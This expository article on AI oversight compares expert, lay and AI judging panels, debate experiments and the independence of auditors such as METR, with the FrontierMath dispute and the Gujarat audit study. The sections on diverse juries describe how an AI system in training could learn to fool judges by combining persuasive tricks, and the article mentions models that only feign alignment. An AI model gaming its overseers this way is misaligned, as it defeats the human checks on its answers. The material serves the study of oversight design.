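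Hiding who commissioned a review from an expert also doesn't change her existing beliefs. If she thinks chatbots should never give medical advice, she may fail a good answer regardless of who hired her. Choosing experts at random stops either side from seeking out people with convenient beliefs, but it doesn't help if most of the profession shares those beliefs. An expert who hopes for future work from AI companies may also be lenient towards all of them, even if she doesn't know which one is paying her.

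Blinding is most difficult in a full audit. There is usually no opposing side that might have commissioned the audit, so auditors paid by the developer know whom they could offend. They also need to interview the developer's staff and read its internal records, which reveal its identity. The developer could still ask blinded specialists to grade the model's answers and commit to their grades in writing before the auditors see them. The auditors would then have less room to interpret those answers in the developer's favour, but they would still know who the developer was when deciding whether it had tested the right things.

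## Can a panel combine expertise with impartiality?

A panel can combine expertise with impartiality if its expert and lay members tend to make different mistakes. Extra judges who share a mistake add very little, and in a majority vote they can make the verdict worse. In experiments with AI debates, pooling people's separate votes seems to have helped a little, but letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not.

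### When more judges help

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a majority should be right. His jury theorem applies to questions with two possible answers, such as whether the chatbot's ibuprofen advice is safe. It assumes that every judge has the same probability p of being right, and that one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. If p is above one half, a majority is right more often than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. For three judges,

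accuracy of the majority = p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

because the majority is right when all three judges are right or exactly two are. Three judges who are each right 70% of the time have a majority that is right 78% of the time. Nine such judges reach 90%.

If each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right. Three judges who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority 35% of the time, and nine produce one 27% of the time. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) describes the theorem as resting on a "knife's edge" for this reason.

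Persuasion can push judges' accuracy below 50%. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, manipulative rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side. If nine judges are each right 55% of the time, their majority is right 62% of the time. If a dishonest debater gained 8.6 points, each judge would be right about 46% of the time, and the majority's accuracy would fall by 21 points to 41%.

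### When judges share mistakes

Condorcet's assumption of independence rarely holds exactly, because judges read the same transcript and experts may have learned from the same textbooks. The effect of this dependence is easiest to see when a panel averages its judges' scores.

Suppose n judges each have random errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they always make the same error. The variance of the judges' total score is nσ² plus ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different judges. Dividing by n² gives

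variance of the average = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The variance of a panel's average judgment depends on the number of judges, n, the variance of each judge's error, σ², and the correlation between any two judges' errors, ρ. When ρ is 0, the variance of the average is σ²/n, so noise shrinks as the panel grows. When ρ is positive, the variance never falls below ρσ², however many judges there are.

In the earlier comparison of single judges, the haematologist had a bias of 1.5 and a variance of 1, while the bus driver had no bias and a variance of 4. The table shows the results for nine judges of each kind.

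| Panel of nine | Bias² | Variance of the average | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haematologists with the same bias | 2.25 | 0.11 | 2.36 |
| Bus drivers, errors unrelated | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Bus drivers, errors correlated at 0.54 | 0 | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| Bus drivers, after training gives them all a bias of 2.5 | 6.25 | 0.44 | 6.69 |

A single haematologist was a better judge than a single driver. But a panel of nine drivers is much better than a panel of nine haematologists, because averaging removes most of the drivers' noise and none of the haematologists' bias. The drivers' panel loses this advantage if the correlation between their errors exceeds about 0.54, assuming the haematologists' random errors are uncorrelated. If the haematologists' random errors were as correlated as the drivers' errors, the threshold would be about 0.72.

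Mixing the two groups helps most when neither is clearly better. If the drivers' errors have a correlation of 0.54, each panel has an error of 2.36, and averaging their scores equally halves it to 1.18 because one panel's bias is unrelated to the other's noise. But if the drivers' errors are unrelated, an equal average has an error of 0.70, which is worse than the drivers' 0.44 alone. The haematologists should then have only about 16% of the weight, which lowers the error slightly, to 0.37. A developer would need to test both groups on questions with known answers to choose sensible weights.

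AI judges' errors can be highly correlated. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked the same model for several verdicts on each item in a difficult test and measured the correlation between the errors. It was 0.94–0.97 for one family of models and 0.66–0.71 for another. At a correlation of 0.7, averaging nine scores reduces noise only as much as averaging about 1.4 independent scores. Predictions that assumed independent votes were typically wrong by eight or nine percentage points, compared with less than one for predictions that allowed for the correlation.

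Yang and colleagues found that juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their members had made errors independently. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the strongest models made mostly the same mistakes. Human judges probably differ from one another more than copies of a model do, but haematologists who all trained in the same tradition could also share mistakes.

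### Votes after an AI debate

Carro and colleagues tested panels as well as single judges. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror molecules, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both statements in a pair in debates and for one in consultancies. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

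Participants first said what they believed about the general topic, for example whether supersonic aircraft exist. The researchers used these answers to balance people who started with a true belief against those who started with a false one. Participants then chose between two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again.

| Arrangement | Sample | Before | After the debate or consultancy | After discussion |
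|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, one judge | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, one judge | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Debate, confidence-weighted vote of three | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

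The gains for single judges and for both kinds of vote were statistically significant. Those for the two discussion groups were not.

Before the single-judge debates, judges were right less than 50% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Those with a false general belief chose the right specific statement only 20% of the time, because the researchers had written the false statements to fit that belief. Accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if the debates had merely confused everyone into guessing. But guessing would also have led about half of the judges who started with the right answer, or 19 people, to switch to the wrong one. Only four did, while 19 switched from wrong to right. The debates therefore corrected people much more often than they misled them, although the final accuracy of 57.6% is still poor for an overseer.

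The consultancy group started ten points above the debate group, so it finished only nine points below it, a gap that could be chance in samples of this size. It is more worrying that the consultancy participants' average confidence rose from 57% to 73% after they questioned the consultant, while their accuracy fell slightly.

The panels of three never voted together. Carro and colleagues formed them afterwards from people who had read the same debate separately. Across the three experiments that supplied the answers, about 59% of people were right after the debate. Condorcet's formula predicts that a majority of three such people would be right about 63% of the time, close to the 62.5% in the table. The comparison is approximate because the groups used only some of the participants, but it suggests that voting added a few points and that most of the 19-point improvement came from the debate.

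Weighting votes by confidence produced the highest final score, but only two more of the 72 groups were right than under a simple majority. Weighting had the same two-group advantage before the debate, so the number of correct groups rose by 14 under both methods. Confidence still helped indicate which verdicts were right in the single-judge debates and human discussion groups. After the debate, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those held with at least 75% confidence.

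Who was on the panel mattered more than how the votes were counted. After the debate, the majority vote was right in 83% of groups where most members had started with a true belief about the topic, but in only 42% of groups where most had started with a false one. A vote can't correct a misconception that most of the panel still holds. The statements covered fairly simple facts, and no subject expert had checked them, so the results may not carry over to a complicated safety claim.

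### When discussion helps

After reading the debate, people in the human discussion groups talked in an online chat room for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator encouraging everyone to take part. Their accuracy did not improve, but their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. A panel that reports more confidence after discussion may therefore be no more reliable than before.

Discussion improved accuracy much more in an experiment reported in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017). At a live event, 5,180 people estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five, and each group had one minute to agree on an answer to some of the questions. The average of just four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of the 1,400 initial estimates from people in groups with complete data.

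A second try alone does not explain the improvement, because when people revised their answers to questions they hadn't discussed, the average improved by less than 3%. The groups' agreed answers were also less biased than the average of their members' first estimates, which averaging alone could not have achieved. After discussion, estimates within a group were closer together, which made their errors more alike, but estimates from different groups were further apart. Navajas and colleagues found that the average of five revised estimates, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of everyone's initial answers. A developer with 45 judges might therefore get better answers by having nine groups of five discuss a question separately than by having all 45 discuss it together.

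The two experiments may have reached different results because their tasks differed. Someone who knows the height of one storey and someone who can guess the number of storeys can work out a height that neither knew. Judges choosing between two statements have less to combine, especially after both AI debaters have given their best arguments. Estimates that are too high can cancel out those that are too low, while each vote is either right or wrong. Meeting face to face may also have helped the groups at the live event. Mercier and Claidière's *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* describes how discussion reduces the diversity and independence that crowds depend on, yet can make individual answers more accurate when groups are small.

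Discussion is also more useful when members bring different perspectives. Samuel Sommers (2006), in *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, had all-white mock juries and mock juries with both white and Black members deliberate on the trial of a Black defendant. The mixed juries exchanged a wider range of information, and not only because of what the Black jurors contributed. White jurors on mixed juries cited more facts of the case and made fewer errors than those on all-white juries. The jury's composition also affected white jurors before discussion began, making those on mixed juries more lenient towards the defendant.

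The number of factual errors is a better sign of careful judging than the verdict, since a more lenient jury isn't necessarily more accurate. Race was also directly relevant to that case. The result doesn't show that racial diversity would improve verdicts on drug interactions, or that a mix of professions would have the same effect. But a haematologist who expected patients and pharmacists to question her might well check her facts more carefully than she would among other haematologists.

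The study by Carro and colleagues compared diverse and uniform panels of AI judges, but not of human judges. The researchers instructed the AI judges to start with either true or false beliefs. Uniform panels consisted of copies of one model. Diverse panels drew on five models, and their judges also had different demographic descriptions, such as a religion and a political affiliation.

Discussion raised the accuracy of judges on diverse seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. On uniform panels, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance. The difference seems to come from how judges in the minority responded to pressure. On uniform panels of seven, 16.5% of minority judges who started with the right answer gave it up, while only 8.6% of those who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one. On diverse panels, 11.1% gave up the right answer and 27.8% switched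 to it. Forcing three copies of the same model to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

The models and the descriptions varied together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. Carro and colleagues also did not test voting on diverse panels. *SLMJury* tested a different form of discussion between AI judges and found that every group that debated its verdicts did worse than its strongest member alone.

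### Diverse juries and judge hacking

Diverse juries could also be harder to exploit. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) make a theoretical argument for this in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*.

On a panel of nine judges, three might trust technical jargon too much, three might trust patients' stories too much, and three might trust whoever sounds more certain. An argument full of jargon would persuade only the first three, so the other six could still reject it. If all nine trusted jargon too much, they would accept the argument unanimously.

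However, the AI system could put jargon and a patient's story into the same argument and win six votes. The system would tend to learn such combinations during training, and how quickly might depend on the reward. If the developer rewards the share of votes won, as the Google DeepMind team did with its repeated verdicts, jargon alone adds three-ninths of the maximum reward, and the system can learn one trick at a time. If only the majority verdict counts, jargon alone helps only in close cases. The system should then learn tricks more slowly, but it would also be slower to learn good arguments that convince only a few judges at first.

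Judges with different backgrounds can still make the same errors. A haematologist, a patient and a lawyer could all prefer longer answers, for example. In the study by Carro and colleagues, when most judges on a uniform AI panel shared a false belief, they usually kept it, and increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy. Voudouris, Witte and Akata had predicted that shared biases would have this effect.

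They also consider the worst case crucial. An AI system in training can search through many claims for one that fools the panel, so a panel that is right about a typical claim may still be unsafe. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters argued for fixed statements and could not search in this way. A fairer test would let an AI system train against a diverse panel and a uniform one for equally long, and measure how often each approved wrong answers.

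A panel may also lose its diversity during selection. *Selecting Proportional Juries* (Takatsuji, 2026) studies what happens when two opposing sides select a jury. In one example, they choose ten jurors from 100 candidates, 30 of whom belong to a minority. If each side can strike 45 candidates, the side that dislikes the minority can remove all 30. If each side instead picks five jurors, the side that likes the minority can fill half the jury with minority members.

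If 30 of the 100 candidates to judge the warfarin dispute had clinical training, a developer with a weak case could likewise strike all of them. Takatsuji proves that certain mixtures of striking and picking let each side guarantee its preferred group a proportional share, here at least three clinicians or seven laypeople. With these numbers, the rules would have to give one side roughly nine strikes for every juror the other side picks, and stay close to that ratio throughout the selection. A proportional share would keep clinicians on the panel, but three may not be the right number.

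### Experts advise, laypeople decide

A panel can give its members different jobs. In an ordinary jury trial, experts testify and laypeople decide, which keeps the verdict away from people with a professional stake. The arrangement works only if laypeople can tell which experts to trust.

Abramowitz and colleagues analyse a version in which a judge doesn't answer the question but decides how much each expert's vote counts. If the judge knew that an expert was right with probability p, the best weight would be

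weight = log(p / (1 − p)).

A panel can weight each expert's vote by the natural logarithm of the odds that the expert is right. The weight is zero for an expert who is right half the time, and negative for one who is usually wrong. In one example, three experts are right 60% of the time, one 70% and one 90%. The best expert's weight is 2.2, more than the other four weights combined, so the panel should always follow that expert and will be right 90% of the time. A simple majority would be right 82% of the time.

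A lay judge can come close to the best result. Suppose he would be right only 60% of the time alone, and he estimates each expert's reliability from how often the expert agrees with him. Good experts agree with him slightly more often than poor ones, so he ranks them correctly even though he underestimates how much they differ. The resulting vote is right 89.8% of the time.

The bus driver could estimate these rates only after seeing the experts answer many questions, and the calculation assumes that his errors are unrelated to theirs. If he and one haematologist both believed that food makes ibuprofen safe with warfarin, he would trust her more because of their shared mistake. A judge who is usually wrong would do even worse, giving the most weight to the least reliable experts. In simulations by Abramowitz and colleagues, using more than one judge rarely helped, adding experts was often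 more useful, and sometimes having no judge was better than risking an incompetent one.

Another way to divide the work is to give each group the question it is better placed to answer. Haematologists could estimate how many extra bleeds the chatbot's advice would cause, and a lay panel could decide whether that number is acceptable. But the experts can influence the panel's decision by how they present their estimate. "Twice the risk" and "one extra bleed per thousand patients" might describe the same finding, yet could lead a lay panel to different verdicts. The panel should see the estimate in several forms, along with any disagreement among the experts.

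### Do experts dominate mixed panels?

When experts and laypeople decide together, the laypeople may follow the experts, which is not always a fault. In the example with five experts, the best possible rule let one person decide everything. On real juries in Arizona, the jurors who understood the evidence best tended to have the most influence.

A panel can go wrong when its members defer to confidence or status instead of knowledge. In a follow-up experiment, Navajas and colleagues asked 100 people how their groups had reached agreement. Sharing arguments and reasoning together scored highest, at 7.7 out of 10, but following whoever sounded most confident came second, with scores between 6.0 and 6.9. A haematologist who spoke confidently could therefore sway a mixed panel through her manner as well as her knowledge. If she received fees from the developer, they would then affect the lay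 members' votes as well as her own.

Mixed courts have long put professional and lay judges on the same panel. In Germany, one professional judge and two lay judges decide many criminal cases together. The lay judges can outvote the professional, and they vote first so that the professional's vote doesn't influence theirs. But the professional leads the discussion before the vote. Gerhard Casper and Hans Zeisel, who studied these courts around 1970, found that lay judges seldom changed the verdict.

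American juries, which deliberate without a judge, disagreed with the judge in about a quarter of trials. German lay judges may have deferred to the professional judge, although the comparison is rough because German courts also try defendants who have confessed. If they did defer, the court gained little from their independence. An AI oversight panel could ask every member to record a verdict and reasons before any discussion. The organisers could then see how often lay members changed their minds and whether they moved towards the right answer.

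Jury learning avoids discussion altogether. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Jury Learning* for tasks such as deciding whether an online comment is abusive, where people disagree about the right label. Standard methods tend to train a model on the majority's view. In jury learning, the developer states whose views should count and in what proportions. For the ibuprofen reply, a developer might specify a jury of four pharmacists, four people who take warfarin and four members of the general public. The method would then work as follows:

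1. A model learns to predict how each individual rater would label an example.
2. The program picks raters who fit the developer's description.
3. It predicts their verdicts on the new example and combines them.
4. It repeats this with other raters who fit, so that the result doesn't depend on one selection.

When people who work on such systems designed their own juries, their choices changed about 14% of the classifications. The pharmacists can't dominate a jury like this, because the jurors don't talk to each other and the proportions are fixed in advance. But the patients can't learn from the pharmacists either, so a misconception that most of the patients share will go uncorrected. Because the jurors' verdicts are predictions, an AI system trained against them could also exploit errors that no real pharmacist or patient would make.

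The method also leaves open who should choose the jury. A developer that wanted its chatbot to pass could give most of the seats to groups that rate it generously. But it would have to write the proportions down, so a regulator could demand them and work out how the verdict would change if the pharmacists had six seats instead of four.

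## Who can audit an AI developer without depending on it?

Nobody can yet audit a leading AI developer without depending on it in some way. Auditors need access to unreleased models and internal records, money to pay skilled staff, and current knowledge of how developers build and test their systems. Developers are the main source of all three. Money is probably the easiest to get elsewhere. In an experiment with polluting factories in India, auditors reported far more honestly once the factories no longer chose or paid them.

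### Access, money and inside knowledge

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models. When METR (2025) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, it relied partly on unpublished evidence from the company. Anthropic provided internal documents, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees. Such a reviewer can judge whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusions, but may never learn about a failed test if no one mentions it.

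METR has since gained much deeper access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team began receiving "employee-like access" in October 2026. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that it cannot veto them publishing their conclusions.

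A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that such an arrangement would not be a real check, because Anthropic could end it at any time. Gyges also doubted that METR, with about 35 employees, could keep track of a company that employs thousands.

METR refuses cash from AI developers but accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges considers a form of payment. Its money comes from donors, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding through a RAND Corporation programme to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects Coefficient Giving intended the money for METR but admits this is unproven.

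Few people outside the developers have trained a leading model, so evaluators hire from developers, and people move between the two. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano worked on debate at OpenAI before Barnes founded METR and Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. Christiano later joined the US government's AI Safety Institute. Former developer employees know where to look for problems, but they may be judging former colleagues, and a younger evaluator may hope to work for the developer one day. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. The ties could make METR too lenient, though they don't show that it has been.

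### The FrontierMath dispute

The dispute over FrontierMath shows how a developer's money can weaken a test even if nobody cheats. The research organisation Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored just over 25%. Earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI had also paid for the test, Epoch AI's FrontierMath. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about the arrangement.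 In January 2025, after a contractor complained online, Epoch explained who owned the problems and who could see them.

In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the benchmark material. According to The Decoder, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its FrontierMath score accurately, but wrote that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out problems. This does not show that OpenAI misused the problems, but outsiders who wanted to rely on the score had to trust a promise they could not check.

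Holding back 50 solutions was a sensible but limited remedy. If a model could solve 25% of such problems, its score on 50 of them would usually fall between about 13% and 37% by chance. The held-out set could therefore expose a model that had memorised most of the answers, but might miss a smaller unfair advantage. Epoch was free to test any model and publish the results, but it could not share the OpenAI-owned problems with another evaluator without written permission, which made its work harder for others to repeat.

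### How auditors come to share a client's view

Auditors can favour a client without meaning to. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this process moral seduction. They wrote after a series of American accounting scandals, including the collapse of the energy company Enron, in which auditors had approved misleading accounts. In their view, most professionals don't notice the gradual build-up of pressure to slant their conclusions. The professionals sincerely believe that their judgments are justified, so their assurances of independence deserve little weight.

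An AI evaluator might accept a developer's explanation that an alarming test result came from a software fault, and the explanation could well be right. After accepting several more explanations over the following months, the evaluator may need much stronger evidence to raise a concern than they did at the start, even though they never decided to be lenient with the developer.

Experiments support part of this account. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that affiliation with an interested party biased people's judgments even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgments matched their public ones, which suggests they believed what they said. Expert witnesses in the earlier experiment on adversarial allegiance also often failed to see their own bias.

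Moore and colleagues argue that the accounting profession tended to protect the appearance of independence more than independence itself. In 2000, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed to ban auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audited. The big accounting firms lobbied hard against the ban, and the final rule let them continue consulting as long as clients disclosed what they paid. After the accounting scandals that followed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the partner in charge of an audit to rotate every five years, but it let the same firm keep the client, and a new partner from that firm has the same reason to keep the client as the old one.

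### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

The strongest evidence that better arrangements can produce more honest audits comes from Gujarat, India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years. The law required certain highly polluting plants to hire and pay a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year. It already included safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

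The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average, often less than the measurements should have cost.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
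4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeated ones earned more.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. For airborne particles, the auditors had tended to report false figures just under the limit, which made a plant look legal without looking suspiciously clean.

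| System | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Repeated readings just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Even with the new system, auditors reported far more of these readings than the colleges found, so some false reporting probably continued.

Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at plants under the new system. Better auditors volunteering for the new system therefore doesn't explain the improvement.

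Plants in the new system responded by polluting less, and six months after the last audit visits their pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The size of the average reduction is also uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group affected it, and the estimate fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings. The regulator's willingness to punish offenders probably mattered too. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. An honest report on an AI model might change much less if nobody had the power to act on it.

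The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some repeat visits. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, which suggests this pay had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

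### Would the same system work for AI?

The repeated readings gave Duflo and colleagues a direct measure of auditors' bias. For each pollutant, they calculated

difference = (auditor's reading − repeated reading) / standard deviation,

and then averaged the differences. Errors in opposite directions cancelled out, so an honest but careless auditor could score close to zero, while one who consistently understated pollution could not. Repeating 20% of readings is also a strong deterrent for someone who cheats often. An auditor who falsified ten readings would have an 89% chance that the colleges repeated at least one.

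A regulator could do something similar for the chatbot in the warfarin dispute by having a second team put a random sample of the auditor's medical questions to the same version of the model and count the dangerous answers. The team would have to run the test enough times to account for random variation in the answers. No comparable measurement exists for other parts of an audit, such as whether a developer has looked for the right dangers. A regulator could ask a second expert to judge this too, but a disagreement wouldn't show which expert was biased.

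In its response to a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the framework's most important requirements, including third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. Choosing auditors at random would not solve this problem, because they would still lack a reliable test.

There are far fewer leading AI developers than polluting factories. If three evaluators took turns auditing five developers, each would soon be auditing the same developers again. Random assignment would still stop a developer from picking the most lenient evaluator, but it would do less to reduce an evaluator's wish to stay on good terms with the whole industry.

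Much of the cheating in Gujarat was probably deliberate, since auditors who reported a measurement they hadn't taken must have known the number was false. Moral seduction could be harder to fix with money, because people who don't realise they are biased can't choose to stop. An auditor in Gujarat spent only about three days a year at each plant. Evaluators who work in a developer's offices for months can see much more, but they also have more time to adopt its view of what counts as normal.

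### Who counts as qualified and independent?

European rules already require some assessors to be both expert and independent. The EU AI Act created a scientific panel to advise the authorities on general-purpose AI models. Its members must have expertise in AI, show "independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models", and be able to work "diligently, accurately and objectively". The European Commission can appoint panel members, or other experts who meet the same criteria, to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for these models took effect in August 2026.

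The EU's voluntary code of practice deals with evaluators that developers appoint themselves. For models that could pose the most serious risks, signatories promise to use "adequately qualified independent external evaluators". They are exempt if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and fail to appoint one. The code isn't binding, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* reports that the Commission plans to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow it.

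As of early December 2026, the United States had only proposals, which differ over who should choose and pay the evaluator. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to make developers submit their most powerful models to a Department of Energy testing programme. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026, would instead require third-party audits, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026).

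Anthropic has drafted its own bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a system in which evaluators register with the Commerce Department and developers may pay them if payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". Evaluators who found certain imminent dangers would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

Even with a ban on results-based fees, an evaluator has a financial reason to please the developer if the developer can choose its evaluator each year. Suppose an evaluator earns $5 million a year whatever it reports, but a critical report lowers its chance of being rehired from 90% to 50%. An honest but critical report would then cost the evaluator an expected $2 million the next year. In Gujarat, the new system removed this pressure by taking the choice of auditor away from the plant.

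The SAFE AI Act would rely more on the government. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026 and are still seeking comments on the text. Maloy, the Republican among them, said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to Jacobs, it would also create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

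Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require embedded evaluators, who work inside the companies they assess. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists them among five principles for legislation, alongside testing and auditing, risk assessments and limits on the pace of development. An earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), describes them as third-party teams who would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.

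Anthropic's published criteria say that the evaluators it works with need expertise in assessing leading models, including how tests can mislead, such as when a model only pretends to share its developer's goals. Evaluators also "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating" or depend on it financially or operationally. This independence requirement is narrower than the one for the EU's scientific panel, whose members must be independent of every provider. Someone who owned shares in a rival would fail the EU's requirement but could pass a rule that covered only the company under review.

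### Four ways to organise an audit

No existing or proposed arrangement does best on expertise, access and independence all at once.

| Arrangement | Expertise | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays the auditor | Can be high, because developers can afford specialists | Deep, if the developer agrees | Weak, because the developer can hire someone else |
| Central fund pays, with random assignment | Depends on who qualifies and how well the fund pays | Needs a law or binding contract | Strong against one developer, weaker against the industry |
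| Government evaluators | Limited by public pay and recruitment | A law can compel it | No fees from developers, but possible political pressure |
| Nonprofit evaluators | High, but with few staff | Usually voluntary | No fee if they refuse one, but possible ties through donors and staff |

Accenture's work for Anthropic is an example of the first arrangement. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the consulting firm will place evaluators inside Anthropic to attack its newest models and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, so a report that forced Anthropic to withdraw a model could disrupt Accenture's own business. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet.

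Creating a central fund is simple in principle. A regulator could charge every large developer a fee based on its size and use the money to pay auditors. Developers would still provide the money, but none could withhold it from a particular auditor. Auditors' pay would need to compete with the salaries developers pay, or the fund would attract people unable to do the job. In Gujarat, auditors received a flat fee of nearly twice the usual price.

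Government evaluators have the clearest route to access. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Gyges objects that bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers, while METR can do only what Anthropic allows. Legal powers would answer that objection but would not guarantee a fair verdict. A government that wanted its country's developers to stay ahead might discourage its evaluators from delaying a model, and evaluators on public salaries could hope for a better-paid job at the company they inspect.

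A regulator could combine these arrangements by using its legal powers to secure access, assigning nonprofit and commercial auditors at random, paying them from a central fund, and having its own staff repeat some of their tests. Keeping these jobs separate would prevent a developer from escaping a critical audit by winning over one organisation. It would also give more people access to secret information, which would increase the risk of leaks.

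### Would strict rules exclude the best auditors?

Strict conflict-of-interest rules might exclude most of the people who can do the work. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that people with a stake in a field are often those who know it best. This applies especially to AI, because people who have recently trained a leading model almost certainly did so at a developer, and many will have received shares. Excluding members with conflicts from drug advisory committees lowered the committees' average expertise. An auditor with no ties to the industry might accept a misleading test that a former insider would question at once.

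The best reply is the Gujarat experiment, in which the same audit firms reported more truthfully when someone other than the companies they audited chose them, paid them and checked their readings. A regulator may therefore be able to keep many experienced auditors and change the terms on which they work. The result is less reassuring for embedded evaluators, whose bias may come from friendship or a shared outlook instead of fees.

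Rules can also treat different conflicts of interest differently. A ban on shareholding need not exclude anyone permanently, because a former employee can sell their shares before an audit starts. A waiting period before auditing a former employer would lose more expertise, because knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. Former employees could audit a different developer in the meantime, though a regulator would need to check that they were not unduly harsh on their former employer's rival.

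Conflicted experts can also contribute to an audit without deciding its result. The haematologist with consulting fees could write questions about warfarin and define a dangerous answer before anyone tested the chatbot. An auditor without such ties would then run the test and decide whether the results supported the developer's claim. The haematologist could still favour the developer by choosing easy questions, so a second specialist should add some that neither she nor the developer had seen.

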